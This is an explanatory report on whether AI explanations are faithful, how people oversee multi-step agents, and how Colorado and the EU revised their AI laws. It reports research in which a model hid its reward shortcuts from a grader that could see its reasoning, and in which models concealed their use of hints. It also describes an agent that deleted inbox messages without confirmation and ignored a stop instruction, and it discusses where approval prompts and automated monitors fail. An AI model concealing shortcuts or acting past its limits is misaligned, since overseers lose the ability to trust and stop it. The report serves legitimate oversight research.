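Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, analyses a training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning, so the reasoning could affect the model's reward. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

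If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number left out of the model's explanations rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned in them fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored only the explanations would have thought the problem was shrinking.

This was one small run, and the model was never part of a product. But in a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so letting the grader see the reasoning was probably the cause. Models can also leave shortcuts out of their reasoning without being penalised for mentioning them. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

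The shop could cause a similar problem by training the model on staff ratings of its letters. Staff will prefer a letter that cites the refund policy to one that cites a manager's bad mood, whichever reason is true.

Rewarding explanations that pass an experimental test would be safer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a method in which an explanation should mention a fact if, and only if, adding that fact changes the decision. The training software runs the decision with and without the fact, and rewards the model when the explanation matches the result. This reduces the reward for inventing a plausible explanation, but only for facts that somebody has thought to test.

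### What the inside of a model can reveal

Evidence from inside the network is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases, not apparent from the text alone, where the model had constructed an argument to fit an answer it had been given.

Researchers can also train a probe, a simple program that looks for a particular pattern in a network's activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did as well as another language model that read the entire chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better still. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so one that looks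 for a manager's opinion won't detect that the customer's postcode decided the case.

Other tools aim to describe a model's activity in ordinary words. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) do this for each token of the written reasoning and use these descriptions to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

Explaining a decision is harder when nobody knows the cause in advance, and the latest evidence on this is discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses that models had given to realistic prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for the random numbers it would produce. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts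 with those names, but only once in 30 when they changed the names to "a" and "b".

They then asked another AI system to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Sometimes it could use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. The tools often picked up the relevant concepts, but almost never how they were connected. One of them, which writes plain-English descriptions, explicitly identified a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

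The same tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers deliberately trained a model to hide something. So they may be useful for investigating a specific suspicion, but they can't yet supply the reasons to give in a letter to a customer. The shop probably couldn't use them anyway if it rents a model over the internet, because suppliers rarely give customers access to the model's internal activity.

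The shop can still rerun the model with one fact changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did. To test whether the 40 days mattered, it would change them to 20, generate 30 new decisions and count the refusals. A fall from 28 of 30 to 2 of 30 would strongly support the stated reason. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost the researchers about $1–2, so the shop could investigate 500 decisions a month for $500–1,000.

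### How accurate the reasons need to be

EU law doesn't require the shop to explain most decisions about blenders. Complaints handling is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and losing a refund on a blender is rarely serious enough for the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to apply. If a bank used a similar model to refuse loans, the requirements would be much stricter.

Even then, the law doesn't demand a complete causal account of what happened in the network, but under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the explanation must reflect the actual assessment. A plausible story that the model invented afterwards would not meet that standard. The AI Act gives companies little technical guidance on how to meet it. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight experts on law, compliance and AI, some of whom feared that companies would offer "superficial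 explanations just to meet regulations".

An explanation's faithfulness matters more when the decision involves more discretion. Suppose the model refused the customer a refund because a note in her file calls her difficult, but the letter cites the 30-day limit. If the shop never makes exceptions, the refusal was correct whatever influenced the model, and she can still contest it by showing that the blender broke on day 25. If the shop does make exceptions for good customers, she might have got the refund without the note, and she doesn't know to challenge it because the letter doesn't mention it.

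A human employee might write the same letter and sincerely believe it. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

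It would therefore be unreasonable to demand perfect self-knowledge from software when no employee has it, but there are good reasons to ask more of software than of an employee. An employee's prejudice affects only the cases she handles, while a single model may draft every letter the shop sends. The shop can also run 1,000 old complaints through the model again with only the names changed, a test that wouldn't work on an employee because she would remember the complaints. If the model then refuses different complaints, the shop has found a problem that no individual letter would have revealed.

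### Letting a written rule decide

The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by having an ordinary program make the decision instead of the model. The model would only extract three facts from the customer's email: which product she bought, when it broke and whether she describes misusing it. The program would then apply the shop's policy, for example by granting a refund if the product broke within 30 days of delivery without misuse. The facts and the rule are a faithful explanation of the decision because the program used nothing else. Robbins proposes something similar for decisions that need an explanation.

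The same idea works for some reasoning problems. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code, and running the code produces the answer. Anyone who can read code can follow the steps, but the translation comes from an opaque model.

The model can also extract facts incorrectly. If it gets each fact right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right in 0.98³, or about 94%, of complaints. With 10,000 complaints a month, about 600 would contain a mistake, though not every mistake would change the outcome. The customer is well placed to catch these mistakes and needs no knowledge of AI to do so. If the letter says her blender broke 40 days after delivery, she can reply that it was 14 days and send a photograph of the receipt.

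The approach fails when a policy depends on judgment, because a program that can compare two dates still can't decide whether an advertisement was misleading or whether a customer deserves an exception. If the shop asks the model to extract "whether the advertisement was misleading", the model still makes that decision opaquely, only at an earlier step.

| Design | What the customer receives | Main weakness |
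|---|---|---|
| The model decides and explains | The model's stated reasons | The reasons may be invented |
| The model decides, and the shop reruns it with facts changed | Reasons that have passed a test | The test misses factors nobody thought of |
| The model extracts facts, and a rule decides | The facts and the rule | Extraction mistakes, and no room for judgment |
| The model extracts facts, and an employee decides | The employee's reasons | Higher cost, and the employee's own biases |

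The shop could use the rule for routine refunds and have an employee decide the rest. She should see the extracted facts but not a draft decision, since the hiring experiments suggest that a draft would influence her. If a tenth of the 10,000 complaints need judgment and take ten minutes each, they would occupy about one full-time employee.

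## AI agents: approving and interrupting work done in many steps

The appliance shop's model drafts one letter at a time, and an employee can read each letter before it goes out. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or accounting software. If a person checks only the final result, the agent may already have made a payment.

### Paying suppliers, step by step

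Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to check and pay 2,000 supplier invoices a month. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the usual work of such agents, including extracting data from invoices, comparing it with purchase orders, triggering payments and reconciling accounts. At six actions per invoice, the agent takes 12,000 actions a month.

| Step | Can the company undo it? | What a person could do |
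|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yes | Check a sample afterwards |
| Compare it with the order and the delivery | Yes | Look at mismatches |
| Email the supplier about a discrepancy | No, though a second email can correct the first | Approve unusual messages |
| Enter the invoice in the accounts | Yes | Monitor daily totals |
| Schedule the payment | Yes, until the bank sends it | Interrupt the agent or cancel the payment |
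| Send the payment | Usually only if the supplier returns the money | Approve large or unusual payments beforehand |

A delay before payment is useful and causes little inconvenience. If the agent schedules every payment for the next morning, a clerk has an evening to cancel mistakes, and few suppliers will mind.

Interrupting an agent partway through a task can cause errors. If someone stops an agent after the bank has sent a payment but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid, it may pay the same supplier again when it restarts. A good stop function therefore finishes processing the current invoice, or reverses the steps already taken, before stopping the agent.

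### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

A person who approves every step can still miss their combined effect. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the request doesn't show that the agent filled the file with complete invoice rows several steps earlier.

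The researchers had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
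| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it better could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests.

Good review also takes time. At 33 seconds each, approving the wholesaler's 12,000 actions would take 110 hours a month, about two-thirds of a full-time job. Approving only the 2,000 payments would take 18 hours.

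### Why people stop reading the requests

Those volunteers made only 12 decisions, while someone who supervises an agent at work may face hundreds. The best data on how people handle that many comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission.

That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. A low override rate among insurance reviewers is ambiguous in the same way, and in both cases a planted error can show whether people are checking. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more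 earlier requests.

Developers may be more careful with real projects than the testers were, since the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also announcing a replacement for manual approval. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habit. They said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

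Many approval requests are also uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

### What the usage figures show

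Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code over time. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next.)

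Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that these users don't intervene much more often. The figures fit both descriptions but don't show whether people interrupted in time or how many harmful actions nobody noticed. Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In 32% of them, users supplied technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

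Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents that other companies had built on its models were irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a change and often reverse it, whereas one in six of the agent's actions at the wholesaler is a payment. The estimate depends on Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether its customers check the work later. So these figures are weak evidence of how closely an accounts department would watch an agent.

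More encouragingly, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, compared with only 3% of individual requests. Some may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but users evidently read plans more critically than requests.

### Fewer approvals and tighter limits

The wholesaler could require approval only for costly or irreversible actions, such as payments above €5,000 or to a new bank account. If 150 payments a month needed approval, a clerk could spend five minutes on each, or 12.5 hours in total, which is less time than she would need to glance at all 2,000. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that software should hold back only the steps that depend on a pending approval, so one disputed invoice need not delay the others. The evidence for selective approval is mostly indirect. Testers grew less careful as requests accumulated, so fewer requests should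 help, but a badly chosen threshold would let serious mistakes through without review.

Limiting an agent's permissions prevents some actions altogether. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because a language model may fail to follow it. An agent that summarises emails should have access only to a function for reading them. The wholesaler could likewise let its agent prepare payments but not release them or change a supplier's bank details. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox although she had told it to "confirm before acting", and carried on when she told it to stop.

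A sandbox is a broader limit, a closed-off environment where an agent can act freely because it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. Sandboxing suits programming better than paying suppliers, since a payment has to take effect outside the sandbox.

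Spending caps limit the damage from mistakes that get through. If the agent can spend at most *C* a day without approval, and staff need *d* days to notice a fault, the most it can wrongly pay out is

*C* × *d*.

If the wholesaler caps payments at €50,000 a day and takes three days to notice a fault, it could lose €150,000. Checking the accounts daily would reduce the possible loss to €50,000 without lowering the cap. As in trading, the cap must apply to the running total as well as to each payment, or a faulty agent could pay the same €900 invoice repeatedly. The cap still won't stop an agent from paying a normal amount to the wrong supplier.

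### Letting another model check

Anthropic offers an automated check as an alternative to manual approval, and it became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. A second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they take effect. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

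The check does worse on subtler mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. An invoice checker could similarly treat "pay everything outstanding" as permission to pay a bill that the company disputes. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

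False alarms were rare, at 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, the wholesaler's agent would trigger about 48 a month, though the rate may be higher or lower for accounting than for programming.

Hossain and colleagues tested a different kind of checker, which records the data each file came from and compares a proposed action with the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of attempts that ended in a forbidden result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

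*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often make users choose between constant requests for approval and an automated reviewer they can barely control. A business should at least be able to add its own rules to the reviewer, as Claude Code allows, and test it with planted errors from the business's own work.

### Deciding before the agent starts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes moving much of the human work to before and after a run. The person responsible writes an agenda with four kinds of content, reviews what the agent did, and revises the agenda for next time. For the wholesaler, it might look like this:

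| Part of the agenda | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay correct invoices on time |
| Limits on authority | Pay only approved suppliers, and never change their bank details |
| Considerations for unclear cases | Small suppliers depend on prompt payment |
| Reasons to call a person | The invoice is 10% above the order, or the bank account is new |

The third part deals with harm that no single action reveals. When cash is short, the agent might delay paying whichever supplier is least likely to complain. Each delay would be defensible, but over six months the agent might have paid the smallest suppliers last every time. A manager who reviews the payments together can see the pattern and change the agenda.

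The proposal is philosophical and has not been tested as a whole. The closest evidence, Yan's experiment, is discouraging. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group that set rules blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer.

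The rules rarely settled whether the agent could act, because participants chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. Step-by-step approval may have worked well here because 18 requests are too few to tire people. Companies may also write firmer rules than these participants did, since many already specify who can spend how much, but that needs testing.

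*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* acknowledges that agendas and inspection records could become a ritual that creates an illusion of control. It also holds that whoever sets the agenda owes an explanation for harm within their responsibility, even if they did nothing wrong, but is to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

### Records that can settle a dispute

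To review what an agent did, people need a record of the run, preferably made by the software that carries out the actions, because the agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a court or regulator often can't answer its questions from ordinary logs, even if nobody has tampered with them. A useful record must also identify legally relevant kinds of events, such as transfers of protected data, and show how events relate to one another.

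| Question | What an ordinary log shows | What else the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone have stopped the payment? | When the agent paid | Who had the power to stop it, and for how long |
| Was the agent authorised to make it? | That the software allowed it | What the authority covered, and whether it was still valid |
| Did protected data leave the company? | That the agent sent a file | What kind of data the file held, and whether the recipient was outside |

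Suppose the log records that a clerk received an alert and that the agent paid the supplier at 14:02. The clerk had a real chance to intervene if the alert arrived the previous afternoon, but not if it arrived two seconds before the payment. This distinction could protect her from blame for a payment she could not have stopped.

Janssen plans to compare how well expert panels answer such questions using different kinds of records, but had not reported results by July 2026. Janssen notes that better records won't guarantee good oversight, because people can falsify them or fail to act on them.

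### Checking a proof instead of every line

For some software, a person can check an agent's work without reading all of it. If an agent writes a program and a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, a separate program can check every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

A person still has to read what the proof establishes. For example, a proof that a program can't crash on any input up to a set size doesn't guarantee that it won't crash on larger ones. The wholesaler could ask for a proof that its payment software never exceeds the daily cap or pays the same invoice number twice, but no proof about the software can establish that the oranges arrived.

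### When an agent becomes high-risk

The wholesaler's agent probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so Article 14 would not require human oversight of it. If the agent also assessed consumers' creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments, it would be high-risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category and that the Act's ordinary rules cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". American bank supervisors have left agents out of their new guidance on models.

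General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they can do many jobs. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat systems marketed for almost any purpose as high-risk. Read literally, they could make a company the deployer of a high-risk system even if it used its agent only for invoices. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing a narrower use, or whether authorities may look at what customers actually do.

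Like the supermarket that added a ranking to its scheduling tool, a business that uses an agent can become its provider.

| What the business does | Who is the provider |
|---|---|
| Buys a finished agent and follows the instructions | The vendor |
| Connects a rented model to its own tools and uses the result under its own name | The business, while the model's supplier has separate duties |
| Puts its own name on a vendor's high-risk agent | The business, though a contract may divide the work differently |
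| Uses an agent outside the high-risk class to rank job applicants | The business |
| Writes an agenda for a vendor's high-risk agent | Unclear, because this might count as a substantial modification |

A vendor that clearly excludes recruitment from its agent's permitted uses can pass the provider's duties to a customer that uses the agent for recruitment anyway. Those duties are hard to fulfil if the customer knows little about how the model works. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises vendors either to block high-risk uses technically as well as by contract, or to design for the most strictly regulated use they can foresee. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

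### Whether these designs satisfy Article 14

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person meets the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It is doubtful that this meets even the letter, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven is not very effective.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* matches its proposal to the abilities that Article 14 lists for overseers. Readable records help the overseer monitor the agent, an agenda stated as reasons helps her interpret what it did, and limits and triggers let her intervene. This reading is plausible, but rules set in advance would not be enough on their own, because the overseer must also be able to override the agent and stop it safely.

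*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes after release in ways nobody can trace. Its overseer would be relying on tests done before the behaviour changed.

### Whether agents make oversight obsolete

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that human approval of agents' actions is no longer a meaningful safeguard. Anthropic argues more narrowly that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule, but its experiment with planted commands supports it.

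Others consider oversight more necessary for agents because they can act on a mistake, such as by sending a wrong payment, before anyone has a chance to reject it. Someone must also decide what an automated checker should block and take responsibility for what it lets through. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* goes further and says that businesses should defer high-risk uses of agents until effective oversight is possible. The record of deployed agents suggests that it is not yet possible.

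Waiting would be too cautious for an agent that pays suppliers, because the wholesaler can cap its losses, delay payments and compare the accounts with its bank statements. The argument for waiting is much stronger for an agent that screens job applicants on its own. A spending cap can't limit the harm to a rejected applicant, and she may never learn that there was a mistake to undo.

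## Colorado and the European Union: what lawmakers kept when they revised their rules

Colorado and the European Union each passed a broad AI law in 2024, and each revised it in 2026 before its heaviest duties took effect. Lawmakers have good reason to delete a duty they think nobody can comply with, so their choices to delete, rewrite or only postpone duties are evidence of which ones they found unworkable. Lobbying and missed deadlines also influenced those choices.

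### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was the first in the United States to impose broad obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It never took effect. Lawmakers delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the new law will cover software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services.

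| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Dropped, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
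| Explanation of an adverse outcome | Principal reasons, and how the system contributed | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Required | Kept, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, "if technically feasible" | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

None of the three duties that Colorado dropped required anyone to explain a neural network. An impact assessment, for example, describes a system's purpose, data, known risks and monitoring. Writing one takes time, but companies already produce similar documents for privacy law. The objections were mainly about cost and legal risk. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that many in the technology industry thought the 2024 law would deter companies from doing business in Colorado. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation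 to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a sponsor of the new bill called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with".

Colorado kept the duties that help one person correct a mistake and dropped those most likely to reveal a pattern of discrimination. A rejected rental applicant can find out that her file contains someone else's eviction, but the landlord no longer has to check whether its software rejects one ethnic group more often than another. She can still sue for discrimination under older laws, but she would have to find much of the evidence herself. The 2026 law makes developers and deployers liable according to their share of the fault and voids contract clauses that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

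### xAI's lawsuit and federal pressure

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law. It claimed, among other things, that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex, while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity.

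The law firm Proskauer (2026) thinks this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order against such laws. The order set up a task force to challenge them in court (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines. A judge then paused enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Polis signed the replacement less than three weeks later.

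Colorado was already trying to change the law when xAI sued, though the timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered. Polis and Weiser had both expressed reservations about the law. The Colorado House Democrats (2026) say the new bill enacted many recommendations from a task force convened by the governor, which had met over the previous six months. The task force therefore began its work well before the lawsuit.

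The new law's content is better evidence of federal influence than its timing. The Justice Department attacked the duty to prevent discrimination, and lawmakers removed it. They kept the duties to notify people and explain adverse outcomes, although xAI's argument about compelled speech could apply to those too. The federal campaign continued after the revision. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal still named Colorado's repealed law.

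### How far the right to human review goes

Under the 2026 law, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the relevant evidence available. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and must not "default to the system output". A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file would not meet these requirements. However, the law exempts most decisions by organisations that federal health privacy law covers, including health insurers, so it would not help most patients denied this way.

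The new limit on human review could excuse more businesses than the old one. Few landlords or lenders could have called a review technically infeasible, because they can nearly always find someone to reopen a file. They could more easily argue that a review costs too much. But reviewing decisions only on request costs far less than reviewing all of them. If an employer rejects 20,000 applicants a year and 2% ask for a half-hour review, the reviews would take 200 hours. Reviewing every rejection would take 10,000 hours, which is more than five full-time jobs.

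How much the right protects people will depend on the attorney general's rules. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August. It requires the deployer to prove that a review would be commercially unreasonable, based on factors such as the harm, the cost and the company's size. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing.

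Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Management may not steer the reviewer, and automated decision software may not assist in the review. The deployer must give the consumer specific reasons within 45 days and keep a record of the evidence and the times of the review. An inspector could use those times to find reviews too short to be genuine. The law firm Seyfarth describes the required review as a "staffed, documented process".

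One of the draft's examples is much less demanding. A shopper is refused a store credit card because her credit score is too low. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, confirms the score and stops. That is sensible if the only dispute is whether the software applied the minimum score correctly. But if the shopper says the score itself is wrong, the review could change the outcome only if the reviewer looked at her evidence.

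The draft also restores a requirement the statute left out, that deployers state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. Under the draft, a deployer that cannot explain those reasons accurately does not comply. The CFPB took the same position on credit in the guidance it later withdrew. Colorado's attorney general evidently did not accept a model's opacity as an excuse, although the draft lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the consumer they are doing so.

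### Objections from business and privacy groups

The department circulated a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, or for a grace period or staged start dates. The department has promised only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that groups from technology, banking and other industries also complained about the short timetable. The complaint is reasonable, because the attorney general can adopt the rules as late as 1 January, the day the law takes effect.

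The Chamber says it would be "operationally infeasible" for deployers to name each source of the personal data they used, including the sources behind a data broker. A landlord knows which broker sold it a report but may not know where the broker got each fact. The Chamber would prefer that deployers disclose only categories, such as "public records", but that would not tell a tenant whom to ask for a correction. Its fallback proposal, that deployers name only the company that supplied the data directly, seems a fair compromise.

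The Chamber also objects to a presumption that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output about the person and reached a decision consistent with it. It argues that a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software for her own reasons. If she and the software are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²).

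But nominal review also produces agreement, and the company is better placed than the consumer to show whether its review was independent. The revised draft lets a deployer rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Shortlists that recruiters drew up before seeing the software's shortlist could serve as that evidence.

Crenshaw says the statute requires only that human review be done by a trained person with authority to override the decision. This leaves out much of the statute's definition of human review, including the duties to consider evidence and not to default to the system's output.

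Privacy advocates think the rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified in October that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Under New York's hiring law, companies mostly decided for themselves that they were exempt, which supports this worry.

Enforcement could be as weak as it was in New York. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks they can. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. From January 2028 he must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has given time to comply, which should at least show whether his department is checking for violations.

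### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI instead of replacing them. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left Article 13, on information for deployers, and Article 14, on human oversight, unchanged.

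When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards and official guidance were late, and that member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies the Act relies on. It warned that starting on time would raise companies' costs. Member states should have appointed their authorities by August 2025, but Poland's, reportedly the first to be fully set up, opened only in October 2026. The Commission's own guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026, but the draft didn't appear until May.

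The Commission originally wanted the duties to start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready for Annex III uses, or 12 months after confirmation for products, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are still missing.

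### The missing standards

Companies can comply with the AI Act without following a technical standard, but if a company follows a European standard that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, each company must decide what "sufficiently transparent" or effective oversight means, and may not find out it was wrong until an inspector says so.

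In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, hoping to finish by the end of 2026. In 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* still listed prEN 18229-1, the standard on transparency and human oversight, as a draft.

Once published, a standard can require a provider to test whether overseers notice errors, but one document can hardly specify how long a recruiter needs to review a shortlist and how long a radiologist needs to review a scan. If it only requires companies to consider how much time reviewers need, companies that follow it will be presumed compliant without much evidence that their oversight works.

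### What compliance might cost

The Commission published cost estimates with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It assumed that an average high-risk system costs €170,000 to develop.

| Cost | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 per system | Provider |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per system | Provider |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Deployer |

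A provider would therefore pay between €9,000 and €14,500, or about 5% to 9% of the system's price. At €40 an hour, the amount for oversight covers 125 to 200 hours of work a year. That is enough to check a sample of decisions and investigate odd results, but it would allow only 750 to 1,200 full reviews at ten minutes each. A bank that had to review every refusal could use up those hours in a few weeks.

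A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, put the cost of the requirements higher, at about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the price, for a company that did none of the necessary work already. A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

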